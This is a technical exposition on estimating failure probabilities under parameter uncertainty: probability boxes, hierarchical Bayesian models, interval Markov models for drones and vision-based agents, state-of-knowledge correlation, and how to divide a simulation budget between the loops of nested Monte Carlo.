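Li and colleagues applied several ways of representing uncertainty to the same small problem. A structure fails when its load exceeds its resistance, and both are Gaussian. If the resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, the failure probability is 267 in 100,000. They then let the resistance have a mean of 45 to 55 and a standard deviation of 9 to 11, and the load a mean of 18 to 22 and a standard deviation of 3 to 5. The table gives failures per 100,000.

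| Description of the parameters | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Fixed values | 267 |
| Parametric box | 5.35 to 2,760 |
| Free box with the same boundary curves | 4.34 to 2,970 |
| Fuzzy sets, widest level | 5.35 to 2,750 |
| Distribution over the parameters, before measurements | mean 2,210; 90% interval 0.041 to 11,000 |
| Distribution over the parameters, after five measurements of each quantity | 90% interval 681 to 20,100 |

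Modest ranges for four parameters produce a parametric box whose upper end is more than 500 times its lower end. This box is slightly too narrow because Li and colleagues searched a million random parameter sets instead of evaluating the corners of the parameter ranges. The exact range is 4.8 to 2,850, so about half the gap between the two boxes at the lower end comes from the search. The small remaining gap is typical of a monotone response. It does not show that the choice of distribution family is harmless, since both boxes have Gaussian boundaries.

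Fuzzy sets give each parameter value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Membership is 1 at the central value and falls linearly to 0 at the ends of the interval. The values with at least a given level of membership form an interval that narrows as the level rises, so the method amounts to a series of parametric boxes of different widths. At a level of one half, all four intervals are half as wide and the failure probability lies between 47 and 1,020 per 100,000. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound falls from about 590 at full width to 22, which suggests that collecting data to narrow the intervals would be worthwhile.

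Li and colleagues point out that the fuzzy result does not show which parameter deserves the effort. In this problem, varying one parameter at a time does show it. Varying the mean resistance alone moves the probability from 58 to 1,010, while varying the standard deviation of the load moves it only from 203 to 365.

The hierarchical model puts a lognormal prior on each parameter, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. These priors are much wider than the intervals, and give a 61% probability that the mean resistance is outside the range of 45 to 55. The hierarchical model's larger spread of failure probabilities in the table therefore reflects different assumptions and is not evidence that probability distributions are more cautious than boxes.

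Li and colleagues then updated the priors with five measurements of each quantity. The measured loads averaged 31 and the resistances 43.6, so the structure was much less safe than the fixed values implied. They report that the intervals narrowed, and the ratio between the ends of the 90% interval did fall from about 270,000 to 30. But the interval's absolute width grew from 11 to 19 percentage points, because the whole distribution moved towards higher failure probabilities.

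All five measured loads exceeded 22, the largest value that the box allowed for the mean load. The box's worst case was therefore only the worst among the values its makers had considered. The method would not have corrected the box because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, neither boxes nor fuzzy sets have a built-in way to learn from new data.

In a second example, a 10-metre-wide foundation resting on soil, fixed parameters gave a failure probability of 3.9%, and a parametric box gave a range of 0.28% to 22%. After five soil measurements, the hierarchical model gave a 90% interval of 13% to 50%.

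They recommend a box when data are scarce and a safe upper bound is enough for the decision, such as whether an existing structure may stay in use. Designing a new structure using only the upper bound can be wastefully conservative. If the box is too wide, they suggest using fuzzy sets to check whether narrower parameter ranges would help. If so, they suggest collecting new data and using a hierarchical model. If narrower ranges barely change the upper bound and the decision depends only on that bound, more data would help little. When it is unclear which model to use, they recommend trying several and checking whether all lead to the same decision.

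### NASA's challenge problems

A single team applied every method in Li and colleagues' example, but NASA has run contests in which many teams analyse the same system. *The NASA Langley Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, sets out the problem for the first contest, whose results appeared in 2014. The problem concerned the flight control of a scaled-down, heavily instrumented transport aircraft, which had to remain stable and follow the pilot's commands. The uncertain quantities included actuator failures, loss of control effectiveness and operating conditions.

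*The NASA Langley UQ Challenge* (Crespo, 2016) describes the contest, in which 11 groups took part. Of the 21 uncertain parameters, some were random with a known distribution, some were unknown constants within an interval, and some had a known distribution family whose parameters lay within intervals (parametric probability boxes). The teams calibrated the model against observations, ranked the parameters, and calculated ranges for the mean performance and the failure probability. Each team then chose four of 17 parameters, received more precise information about them from NASA, and repeated the calculation.

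The teams took very different approaches. Safta, Sargsyan and colleagues used Bayesian calibration and then nested sampling over the unknown constants (*Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Model Calibration, Validation, and Risk Analysis*). Van Buren and Hemez (2014) treated the problem as a search for robust decisions (*Robust Decision Making Applied to the NASA Multidisciplinary Uncertainty Quantification Challenge Problem*). Other teams used random sets or compared distribution curves directly.

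Crespo reports a "considerable spread" in the teams' results. He plots their ranges for the failure probability on scales that run up to 1 before the extra information and up to 0.8 after it. A range of 1 would not rule out any value, so the scales suggest that some teams' ranges were still very wide after the extra information. The teams also disagreed about which parameters mattered most, so they asked NASA for different information.

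Crespo attributes much of the disagreement to choices made during calibration and ranking, which affected every later step. The number of simulations also mattered. Teams drew between 100 and 10,000 random samples for each set of unknown constants, and those with few samples could miss an important part of the performance distribution and so underestimate the mean, which made their ranges look more precise. Crespo warns against treating smaller ranges as better and recommends that teams check whether their results settle as they add samples.

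Two later contests asked teams to design with the failure rate in mind rather than only estimate it. NASA's 2019 challenge, which was not tied to a particular discipline, used a model with five inputs that varied by chance and four unknown constants. Teams had to infer the uncertainty from data and then tune the design. Agrell, Crespo and colleagues (2025) set another design problem with DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies the safety of ships and energy systems. One entry, by Manque, Fritsch and colleagues (2025), in *Taking on the NASA and DNV Challenge 2025*, combined Bayesian calibration with optimisation under both kinds of uncertainty. Design contests test a probability box in practice, because a team trying to lower the worst-case failure rate needs to know which parameter values produce it.

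### When a box is too wide to act on

Li and colleagues themselves call a range from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² too wide to be meaningful. A box that spans a safety limit gives a decision maker no reason to approve or reject the system. A rule based only on the upper end gives an implausible parameter value as much influence as a plausible one.

Crespo replies that an analyst "does not need to apologize" for a wide range if it reflects what is known. Narrowing the range without better information could lead to the wrong decision, so decision makers should sometimes accept that the analysis is inconclusive. He lists three possible causes of an excessive range, which are a conservative method, too little knowledge of the parameters, and a design that is not robust enough. More information or a better design can narrow the range, though he cautions that more information does not always help.

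A wide box can still be useful. The drone's 90% box runs from 2.7 in 10 million to 1.6 in 1,000. The drone passes if the maximum allowed failure rate is 1 in 100, because the whole box is below that limit, and fails if it is 1 in 10 million, because the whole box is above it. The box is inconclusive only for limits inside its range, such as 1 in 10,000.

Either of Crespo's remedies could meet that limit. A record of about 300 gusts with the same average squared strength would bring the upper end down to 9.6 in 100,000. Alternatively, the engineer could keep the 20 gusts and build a controller that withstands gusts up to 5.05 instead of 4, which would bring the upper end down to 1 in 10,000.

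Both calculations use a 90% interval for σ. A 99% interval from the original 20 gusts would be more cautious, but the controller would then have to withstand stronger gusts, up to 6.1. The box avoids a prior over σ, but when its limits come from data, someone must still choose their confidence level.

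## When one unknown parameter governs many steps and episodes

The predictive failure rate, the average of p(θ) over the posterior, is the right probability for a single episode. But a drone that holds its position every day flies thousands of episodes, and the same unknown σ governs the gusts in all of them. Given σ, the episodes are independent because one gust does not influence the next, but to an engineer who does not know σ they are dependent, since each outcome is evidence about σ and so about every later outcome.

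The drone's predictive rate after 20 recorded gusts is 35 in 100,000. Suppose the drone fails in its first episode, and the engineer learns only that it failed. Failures are far more common when σ is large, so the posterior shifts towards large values, and the predictive rate for the next episode rises to about 440 in 100,000. If the drone instead completes 10,000 episodes without failing, the rate falls to about 2.5 in 100,000, even though σ itself is the same in both cases.

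### The chance of a failure in 10,000 episodes

If the failure rate p were known, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 episodes would be 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. The plug-in estimate of 3.2 in 100,000 gives 27%, and the predictive rate gives 97%.

Neither figure describes what the engineer should expect. The plug-in estimate ignores the uncertainty about σ. The other calculation treats the predictive rate as a known constant, as if nature drew a new σ for every episode and had 10,000 chances to draw a bad one. In fact there is one σ, and it is either bad for all the episodes or for none. The engineer should therefore work out the chance of a failure for each σ and take the average last:

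P(at least one failure | D) = ∫ [1 − (1 − p(σ))^10,000] π(σ | D) dσ.

| Calculation | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Plug-in estimate, σ = 1 | 27% |
| Predictive rate treated as a known constant | 97% |
| Chance computed for each σ, then averaged | 45% |
| Lower end of the 90% interval, σ = 0.80 | 0.3% |
| Upper end of the 90% interval, σ = 1.36 | nearly 100% |

The 45% is a fair probability to use for a bet, but the last two rows show that 20 gusts are too few to tell whether the drone is almost certain to fail or almost certain not to.

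The expected number of failures is 3.5 whether or not the episodes share a σ, because expected values add even when episodes are dependent. The chance of no failures at all does change, from 3% if each episode draws a new σ to 55% if all episodes share one. When failures do occur under a shared σ, there are about eight of them on average. The predictive rate is therefore enough for budgeting repairs, but it is badly misleading for judging whether to expect a year without accidents.

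The 97% would be correct if 10,000 drones each flew one episode at a different site and the distribution over σ described how the wind differs between sites, because each episode would then have a separate draw of σ. The engineer has to decide which unknowns the episodes share before calculating anything.

The general rule is to compute the quantity of interest for each value of θ and then average over θ. Averaging the failure rate first gives the same answer when the quantity is proportional to that rate, but it can give a very different one otherwise. For example, the average wait until the first failure is 1/p episodes when the failure rate p is known. Substituting the predictive rate for p gives about 2,800 episodes, while averaging 1/p over the posterior gives about 220 million. The second figure is the correct average, but it is nearly useless because it comes almost entirely from improbably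 small values of σ. The median wait would be more useful, but it must also be calculated with σ held the same across episodes.

### Components that share uncertain data

Nuclear engineers met this problem when they calculated how often several safety components fail together. In *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), Apostolakis and Kaplan warned that when analysts estimate the failure rates of two identical components, such as pumps, from the same data, the two estimates share one uncertainty. If one pump's failure rate is higher than estimated, so is the other's.

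Let q be the unknown probability that a component fails. Two components that share q, and are otherwise independent, fail together with probability q², and the average of this over the analyst's uncertainty is

average of q² = (average of q)² + variance of q.

Multiplying the two average probabilities leaves out the variance and underestimates the risk. For example, an agent might carry two cameras of the same model and crash only if both fail. Suppose each camera's failure probability per episode, q, is uncertain, with a mean of 1 in 1,000 and a lognormal distribution whose 95% point is ten times its median. Multiplying the averages gives one crash in a million episodes, while the correct average is 7.1 in a million. Unlike sensors that heavy rain disables together, these cameras fail independently for any given q. Their failures are dependent in the analyst's estimate only because both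 cameras share the same unknown q.

In its 2008 guidance, EPRI, the research institute of the US power industry, tells analysts who run simulations to draw the failure rate once per trial and use that value for every component of the same type. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, likewise says that analysts must correlate the uncertainties of events quantified from the same data. Both call the effect the "state-of-knowledge correlation".

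How much the correlation matters depends on the width of the distribution and on how much of the total risk comes from such joint failures. If the 95th percentile is three times the median, EPRI calculated that the correction stays below 10% of the total as long as pairs of components that share data contribute no more than about 18% of the risk. If it is ten times the median, that limit falls to about 2%. In several complete models of nuclear plants, the correction was below 10%. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) attributes this to the many different accidents that contribute to the total and to plant-specific data, which split the components into smaller groups. But the effect can be significant for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together. Choi adds that neglecting the correlation can also make analysts discard combinations of failures that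 matter, because they drop those that seem too improbable.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) dispute the standard treatment. They argue that risk analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated, and that the theory gives an overly conservative answer even when applied as intended. They consider it more realistic to treat the data as uncorrelated. The right treatment seems to depend on what the distribution describes. A single draw per trial is correct if the distribution describes ignorance of one rate that all pumps of a type share, but each pump needs its own draw if the distribution describes real differences between individual pumps. Most distributions in practice probably reflect some of both, in which case a single draw would overstate the risk and separate draws would understate it.

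### Fixed, redrawn and adversarial parameters

The same choice arises within an episode. For example, the drone drifts off its post when 100 gusts add up to more than 40. The table shows how its failure rate depends on how we treat σ.

| Treatment of σ during the 100 gusts | Failures per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Fitted value of 1 throughout | 3.2 |
| New draw from the posterior for every gust | 7.6 |
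| One draw from the posterior for the whole episode | 35 |
| Upper end of the 90% interval, 1.36, throughout | 160 |
| Adversary's choice between 0.80 and 1.36 for every gust | about 200 |

Redrawing σ for every gust removes most of the effect of its uncertainty. Over 100 gusts the high and low draws average out, and the sum of the gusts has a standard deviation of about 10.5 in every episode, close to the 10 for σ = 1. With one draw per episode, an episode with a large σ has strong gusts throughout, and those episodes produce most of the failures. A simulator that draws σ inside its time loop, along with everything else it draws, would therefore understate the failure rate by a factor of almost five, with no sign of the error.

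Redrawing the parameter can raise or lower the estimate. It raised the chance of a failure in 10,000 episodes from 45% to 97%, because a single bad draw in any episode was enough to cause one. It lowers the failure rate of the drifting drone, because the drone fails only when many strong gusts occur together.

The adversary in the last row is an imaginary opponent who sees how far the drone has drifted and picks σ for the next gust. Its best strategy is to choose strong gusts until the drone is past the limit, then calm air to keep it there. No constant σ in the interval can do this, so the result exceeds 160, the upper end that a parametric probability box would give. This result is a safe bound if the wind's strength can change in ways nobody has modelled, but an engineer who believes σ is constant during an episode does not need it.

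### Markov models with uncertain transitions

Many tests of autonomous agents use a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. For a self-driving car, a state might combine the distance to the car ahead with whether that car is braking. A Markov decision process adds a choice of actions. The disturbance parameters θ are the transition probabilities, and the same unknown probabilities apply each time the agent returns to a state.

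An engineer can estimate them by counting transitions, with a separate Dirichlet posterior for each state. Suppose the driver ahead braked in 4 of 20 recorded seconds, independently from one second to the next, and the prior adds nothing to the counts. The expected chance of braking in any second is 20%. If the self-driving car fails when the driver brakes for five seconds in a row, putting 20% into the model gives 0.2⁵, or 0.32 in 1,000. Averaging the fifth power over the posterior gives

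(4/20) · (5/21) · (6/22) · (7/23) · (8/24) = 1.3 in 1,000,

which is four times as high. Each further second of braking is evidence that this driver brakes often, and the rising fractions reflect it.

Using only the average transition probabilities is equivalent to redrawing θ at every step. This gives the correct average failure rate if no episode uses the same unknown probability twice and the posteriors for different states are independent. Otherwise, the engineer should draw many complete sets of transition probabilities, solve the chain for each set, and average the resulting failure rates.

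An engineer without a prior can give each transition probability an interval instead, which produces an interval Markov model. Engineers usually solve it by a worst-case recursion that starts at the end of the episode. Let V_k(s) be the highest possible chance of failure within the next k steps from state s. It equals 1 if s is a failure, and V₀(s) is 0 for all other states. For the rest,

V_k(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) · V_{k−1}(s′),

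where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over all lists of probabilities that respect the intervals and add up to 1. Finding the maximum is easy. The engineer gives every next state its lowest allowed probability, then hands out the remainder to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

For instance, suppose that the driver's chance of braking in any second is between 10% and 30%, and that the car fails only if the driver brakes in the first second and does not brake in the next. The recursion starts with the later second, where the worst case is a 10% chance of braking, which leaves a 90% chance that the driver does not brake. For the first second, the worst case is a 30% chance of braking, so the bound is 0.3 · 0.9 = 27%. A driver with a constant chance of braking could cause failure in at most 0.3 · 0.7 = 21% of episodes. The recursion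 gives a higher bound because it lets the chance of braking change between seconds, like the wind chosen by the adversary in the drone example.

Badings, Romao and colleagues, in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, design controllers using a model whose transition probabilities are intervals. In their example, a drone must reach a goal without leaving a safe region. Weather data supply probabilities for the wind, but the drone's mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, so they give it no prior. They divide the space of positions and speeds into regions, which become the states of the model. For each sampled gust, they calculate the set of places where the drone could end up with any allowed mass, and they use these sets to compute the intervals. The controller then maximises the worst-case chance of success.

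In benchmarks, controllers designed this way handled variations in the parameters better than controllers that ignored the uncertainty. The guarantee holds for every mass in the range, at a confidence level that the user chooses to account for the sampling of the wind. It is probably pessimistic, because the recursion may in effect treat the drone as light at one step and heavy at the next. But this lets a computer calculate the bound step by step, which is much harder when one unknown value has to stay the same throughout.

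### Guarantees for agents that steer by camera

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) applies interval models to agents that estimate their situation from images. The uncertain quantity is the error of the vision system, which depends on lighting, weather and other features of the surroundings.

The method divides the agent's state space into tiles, places the agent in each tile many times, and records its estimates. For each tile and each possible estimate, it calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, a cautious confidence interval for a proportion. These intervals, together with the known controller and physics, form an interval Markov model. A model checker, a program that solves such models, then finds the lowest chance of success that the intervals allow.

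The result is a bound on the success probability that holds at a given confidence level. For example, with 95% confidence, the agent succeeds in at least 69% of episodes. The 69% accounts for chance variation between episodes, and the 95% accounts for the limited data used to compute the intervals.

In the last step, Peper and colleagues test whether the model still applies in a new environment. They collect new estimates there and form a Dirichlet posterior for each tile, starting from a uniform prior. They then draw probabilities from each posterior and calculate the share that fall inside the original intervals. This share is the probability that the original intervals cover the new environment at that tile, and they report the median over all tiles as the overall figure.

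One test of the method used a simulated agent that had to come within 2 units of a waypoint in under 100 steps without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. With 576 tiles, 200 estimates per tile and a confidence level of 95%, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest. In separate simulations without any change of environment, the agent succeeded every time, with a 99% interval of 99.5% to 100%. The guarantee is therefore true but very loose, as expected, because an adversary may choose the worst vision errors at every step and the tiles give only the agent's approximate position.

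In a side experiment, shrinking the tiles from 1 unit wide to 0.75 and then 0.5 raised the guaranteed chance of success from 3.6% to 69.5% and then 99.98%. These figures are best compared only with each other, because the main test also used tiles 0.5 units wide and reported 69% to 84%. Even so, a low guarantee may be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous agent.

The check for a new environment separated the cases cleanly. Four data sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, while ten from environments with biased estimates all scored 0.00. The agent's true success rate in the biased environments ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%. But these changes were large, with a bias of at least 2.45 units when success meant coming within 2. Peper and colleagues left out smaller changes, which an engineer would most need help detecting, because they could not be certain whether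 the model still applied.

The median also weakens the guarantee. A safety claim for the whole system needs the intervals to hold at every tile the agent may visit, whereas a median of 0.7 means only that half the tiles score at least 0.7. The minimum over tiles would support the claim, but Peper and colleagues found it too sensitive to tiles with few observations.

Their other test was the mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must swing back and forth in a valley to climb out. A neural network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The guaranteed success rate was at least 99.91% from two reported starting states. In both, the car was already most of the way up the slope and moving at or near its top speed, so this result does not cover the hard part of the task. The model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions for only two state variables. Peper and colleagues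 name this growth in model size as the main limit of their approach.

They also found that demanding more confidence in the original data widens the intervals, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success but makes the intervals more likely to also cover a new environment.

### A robot that updates its failure rate during a mission

Peper and colleagues build their intervals before deployment, whereas Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, recalculate theirs while the robot works. Zhao and colleagues use continuous-time Markov chains, in which each transition has a rate per unit of time, and estimate the rates of common and one-off events differently.

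For events that recur, such as a failed attempt at cleaning, one approach updates a set of priors and takes the range of results. For events that nobody has seen, such as damage that would end the mission, it needs only a partial prior, which gives the probability that the rate lies in each of a few ranges. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that damage happens less than once in 10,000 hours and can say nothing about the other 10%. After 1,000 hours without damage, the expected rate is between 0 and 1.4 per 10,000 hours, whatever the rest of the prior looks like. The upper end comes from a prior that puts the remaining 10% at about 11 per 10,000 hours. A much higher rate would probably have caused damage already, so it is very unlikely after 1,000 hours without any.

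These intervals contain the possible averages of the rate, and the rate itself can lie outside them. The method therefore averages the rate before it calculates the chance of mission failure. This causes little error for rare damage, since the chance of damage during a mission is almost proportional to the rate. But one unknown rate governs every cleaning attempt on the same chain, so repeated failures are more likely than the average rate implies. Updating after each attempt corrects part of this error.

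Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated underwater robot that inspects six chains anchoring floating wind turbines and cleans those with marine growth. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot considers every plan for the remaining chains. It rejects plans that have more than a 5% chance of catastrophic failure or are expected to use more energy than its battery has left, then picks one that cleans the most chains.

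At the third chain, all eight plans passed. The robot tried to clean the chain and failed. It recalculated with less energy left and a lower estimate of its chance of success, and seven plans passed. After a second failure, five passed, and the third attempt succeeded. By the time it reached the last chain, the robot had cleaned three chains, skipped one and found one already clean.

The calculation took longest at the first chain, where there were 64 plans to check, and the number halved with each later chain. Zhao and colleagues judged the delays reasonable for this mission, but they expect the amount of computation to grow with the number of unknown rates. The demonstration shows how the robot changes its plans as evidence arrives during a single mission. Testing the 5% limit would require many simulated missions in which the robot does not know the true damage rates.

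## Nested Monte Carlo: simulating inside a loop over parameters

The drone's failure rate has a formula for every σ, so its posterior mean and percentiles did not require simulation. A real agent's failure rate has no such formula, so the engineer must estimate p(θ) by simulation at many values of θ. The standard method uses an outer loop over values of θ and an inner loop that runs episodes at each one.

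### The double loop

The outer loop draws parameters and the inner loop simulates episodes:

1. Draw θ from its second-order distribution, for example the posterior.
2. Run M episodes with disturbances from p(x | θ) and record the fraction that fail.
3. Repeat both steps N times, with a new θ each time.
4. Sort the N recorded fractions. Their average estimates the predictive failure rate, and the values 5% and 95% of the way up the list form a 90% interval. The share of fractions above a limit estimates the probability that the failure rate exceeds it.

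For the drone, step 1 is to draw a chi-squared variable W with 20 degrees of freedom and set σ = √(20/W). The table compares the exact answers with typical results from N = 1,000 draws and M = 10,000 episodes per draw, or 10 million episodes in total.

| Quantity | Exact | Double loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, per 100,000 episodes | 35 | 35, give or take 11% |
| 5% point, per 100,000 | 0.027 | 0 |
| Median, per 100,000 | 4.2 | 0 |
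| 95% point, per 100,000 | 160 | 160, give or take 12% |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 31% |

About 55% of the draws produce no failure in 10,000 episodes, so the median recorded fraction is zero. The 31% in the last row excludes draws with exactly one failure, whose recorded fraction equals the limit. Including them would give 45%.

### Why simulation error distorts percentiles but not the mean

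Each recorded fraction is the true p(θ) plus a random error from the inner loop. The errors average zero for every θ, so they cancel in the mean, but they do not cancel in a percentile, which depends on the order of the fractions. At the median rate of 4.2 in 100,000, a batch of 10,000 episodes contains 0.42 failures on average. The recorded fraction is zero about two times in three and at least 1 in 10,000 otherwise, so it is never close to the true rate. With M fixed at 10,000, the estimated median stays at zero however large the number of outer draws N becomes.

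The 95% point is affected much less. For a draw at that point, the agent fails about 16 times in 10,000 episodes, so the estimated failure rate has a random error of about 25%. This error moves some draws from below the point to above it, and others from above to below. Slightly more draws lie just below the point than just above it, so more move up than down, and the estimated point is about 2% too high. Most of its 12% error comes from using only 1,000 values of σ.

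### One episode per draw

An engineer who needs only the mean can use the single loop described earlier, with a new θ for every episode. With T = N·M episodes in total, the variance of the estimated mean is

[M · Var(p(θ)) + E(p(θ)(1 − p(θ)))] / T,

which is smallest at M = 1. About 240,000 such episodes estimate the drone's predictive rate to within 11%, a precision for which the double loop needed 10 million. Spending all 10 million this way reduces the error to 1.7%.

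Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) show in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that drawing one parameter value and one episode together each time is enough whenever the outer calculation is linear in the inner average. In aerospace reliability, *Evaluation of failure probability under parameter epistemic uncertainty* calls this joint sampling the augmented approach and calls the double loop the nested approach. Joint sampling is certain to be better only for plain simulation with equal numbers of episodes, and the nested loop did better in Chabridon's comparison.

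When each simulation draws a new σ from the posterior, the outcomes alone don't show how much the failure rate p(σ) varies with σ. They have the same distribution as they would if the failure rate were exactly 35 in 100,000. Information about p(σ) remains only in the σ values recorded with the outcomes, because failures occur mostly where σ is large.

### Dividing a budget between the loops

To estimate the spread, the tester must repeat episodes at each θ or find a substitute. Rainforth and colleagues prove that if the outer calculation is nonlinear, both N and M must in general grow for the error to vanish. For smooth functions of the failure rate, the squared error shrinks like 1/N + 1/M², so the tester should let N grow in proportion to M². Halving the error then takes eight times as many episodes, versus four times in an ordinary simulation. If the function has kinks, their guarantee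 is weaker and halving the error may take sixteen times as many. A third loop, for example over wind records that the engineer might still collect, raises the factor for smooth functions from eight to sixteen.

Percentiles need a separate analysis. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and Zhou, 2017) studies the double loop over a posterior when its upper end is summarized by a high percentile or by the average of everything beyond that percentile. For the drone, the 95% point is 1.6 in 1,000 and the average beyond it is about 4 in 1,000. For both summaries, the random error shrinks like 1/√N and the bias from inner noise like 1/M, so N should again grow like M². You can estimate the constants in these rates with a small pilot run.

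The test case for the rule was a standard normal quantity observed with standard normal noise. A budget of 10,000 runs gave 865 draws with 12 runs each, and a budget of 10 million gave 86,491 draws with 116 runs each. The 95% confidence intervals for the 95th percentile contained the true value in 93.9% to 95.5% of 1,000 repetitions.

With 116 episodes per draw, the drone would almost never fail. In the test, the noise in a single run was as large as the spread across draws, but a drone episode ends in 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.019, while the failure rate has a standard deviation of only 0.0012. Balancing the two errors for the drone's 95% point gives about 4,200 episodes for each of 2,400 draws. This is a rough guide, because the formula treats the recorded fractions as continuous, although they rise in steps of 1 in 4,200.

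### Subtracting the noise

The variance of the failure rate is easier to estimate than its percentiles, because the inner loop inflates it by a known amount. The variance of the recorded fractions is

Var(p(θ)) + E(p(θ)(1 − p(θ))) / M.

With M = 100, the second term is 2.5 times the first, and the recorded fractions have a standard deviation of 222 in 100,000 instead of 119. The tester can estimate the second term from the same episodes and subtract it:

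estimated Var(p(θ)) = (variance of the N fractions) − (average of p̂(1 − p̂)/(M − 1)),

where p̂ is the fraction recorded for one draw. Sun, Apley and Staum (2011), in *Efficient Nested Simulation for Estimating the Variance of a Conditional Expectation*, show that an estimator of this kind has no bias, and that the best M stays bounded as the budget grows. They call this "one-and-a-half-level simulation", since only the outer loop has to grow.

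For the drone, the best M is about 70. With 10 million episodes, the corrected variance then has an error of about 9%, compared with 54% at M = 10,000, where 1,000 draws of σ are too few to represent the rare large values. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (Goda, 2016) reduces the inner loop to two runs per θ. For the drone, the fraction of pairs in which both episodes fail would estimate the average of p², and subtracting the squared mean would give the variance. This method requires no choice of M, and a small correction removes its negligible bias. But with 10 million episodes, both episodes would fail in only about eight pairs, so the error would be about 40%.

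Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, compare corrected and uncorrected estimates of this variance. Without a correction, M has to grow with the budget. For the drone, their formula gives about 1,600 episodes per draw, with an error of roughly a quarter. The jackknife, which removes the bias by recomputing the estimate with some of the inner runs left out, made the error shrink faster only when they estimated the overall mean from a separate batch of runs. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each input's range, can improve the uncorrected estimate, but they warn that it can spoil the bias correction unless M grows with the budget.

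The best division of 10 million plain episodes therefore depends on the summary the engineer wants:

| Summary of the drone's failure rate | Episodes per draw | Draws of σ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 10 million | 1.7% |
| Variance, with noise subtracted | 70 | 143,000 | 9% |
| 95% point | 4,200 | 2,400 | 10% |
| Median | 100,000 | 100 | about a third |

Subtracting the noise corrects the variance but not the percentiles. The standard deviation is a poor substitute for percentiles when the distribution is as skewed as the drone's.

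### Rare-event methods in the inner loop

With plain simulation, the inner loop needs many episodes for some draws of θ because their failure rates are very low. At σ = 0.80, estimating the drone's failure rate with a 10% error would take about 350 million episodes for that single draw.

Importance sampling avoids most of this computation. If the tester draws gusts from a Gaussian centred on 4 with standard deviation σ, 450 episodes estimate the failure rate to within about 10% for any σ in its 90% interval. A thousand draws of σ then take 450,000 episodes, and all the percentiles are accurate apart from the error of using only 1,000 values of σ. Even 45 episodes per draw would be enough, because the resulting 32% error is small compared with the factor of 6,000 spanned by the 90% interval for the failure rate. It would widen the spread of the log failure rate by less than 1%.

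This is harder with a real agent because the tester must find a good sampling distribution for each θ, and the search itself takes simulations. Ordinary multilevel splitting also needs a separate run for each θ because its intermediate thresholds depend on the disturbance distribution, as *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) points out. In aerospace certification, *Efficient Estimation of A-basis and B-Basis Value under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Donfack-Siewe, Morio and colleagues, 2026) combines importance sampling with control variates, which are correlated quantities with known averages that help cancel noise. The method estimates conservative quantiles from a numerical model while allowing for limited material data and for error in a fast approximation of the model.

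The tester can also vary M from draw to draw. If the question is whether the drone's failure rate exceeds 1 in 10,000, a few thousand episodes are enough to settle it for a draw whose rate is 1 in 100, and only draws with rates close to the limit need many more. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) reviews an algorithm of this kind, for which halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many runs instead of eight.

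### Quadrature in place of the outer loop

The outer loop can also be shortened. If the failure rate is a smooth function of one or two parameters, a few well-chosen values can replace a thousand random ones. Gauss-Hermite quadrature prescribes values of a standard normal variable, with weights, so that the weighted sum closely matches the average of a smooth function. The engineer converts each value to the σ at the same percentile of the posterior. With five points, the drone's σ takes these values:

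| σ | Weight | Failure rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.011 | 0.0002 |
| 0.83 | 0.222 | 0.07 |
| 1.02 | 0.533 | 4.2 |
| 1.29 | 0.222 | 93 |
| 1.74 | 0.011 | 1,090 |

The weighted sum gives a mean failure rate of 35 in 100,000, and the same five rates give a standard deviation of 119 in 100,000. Both are within 1% of the exact values. When the rate at each point is estimated from 450 importance-sampling episodes, or 2,250 in all, the mean has an error of about 6%. The point at 1.74 has a weight of only about 1% but contributes 35% of the mean, so a tester who dropped it as improbable would seriously underestimate the failure rate.

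Tootchi and Du (2025), in *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates*, use 5 to 20 such points and run one reliability calculation at each. The unknown in their problem is the error of a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a slow model, but the calculation has the same form when the unknown is a disturbance parameter. For a gearbox shaft, with a surrogate trained on 200 points, their estimates of the mean failure probability were within 6% to 7% of a direct simulation of the surrogate.

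In their smallest example, the quadrature was accurate but the estimated failure probability was far too low. With only three training points, the method gave a mean of 8.4 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of the same size. Direct simulation of the surrogate gave almost the same mean, 8.5 in 10,000. But the original model's failure probability was 40 in 10,000, nearly four standard deviations above the estimate, because the method had averaged over a second-order distribution that was badly wrong.

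The number of points also grows quickly with the number of parameters. Schöbi and Sudret's truss has 14 parameters, and five values for each would make about 6 billion combinations.

### Fitting a response surface

With more parameters, the tester can estimate the failure rate at a limited number of settings, fit a smooth function to the estimates, and evaluate that function at the thousands of outer draws instead of running the simulator. *Statistical Uncertainty Analysis for Stochastic Simulation* recommends this because a bootstrap interval needs a few thousand parameter values, and simulating at each one takes a lot of computation. The paper describes each input distribution by its moments, such as the mean and standard deviation, because distributions with similar moments usually produce similar outputs. This description fails for some heavy-tailed distributions.

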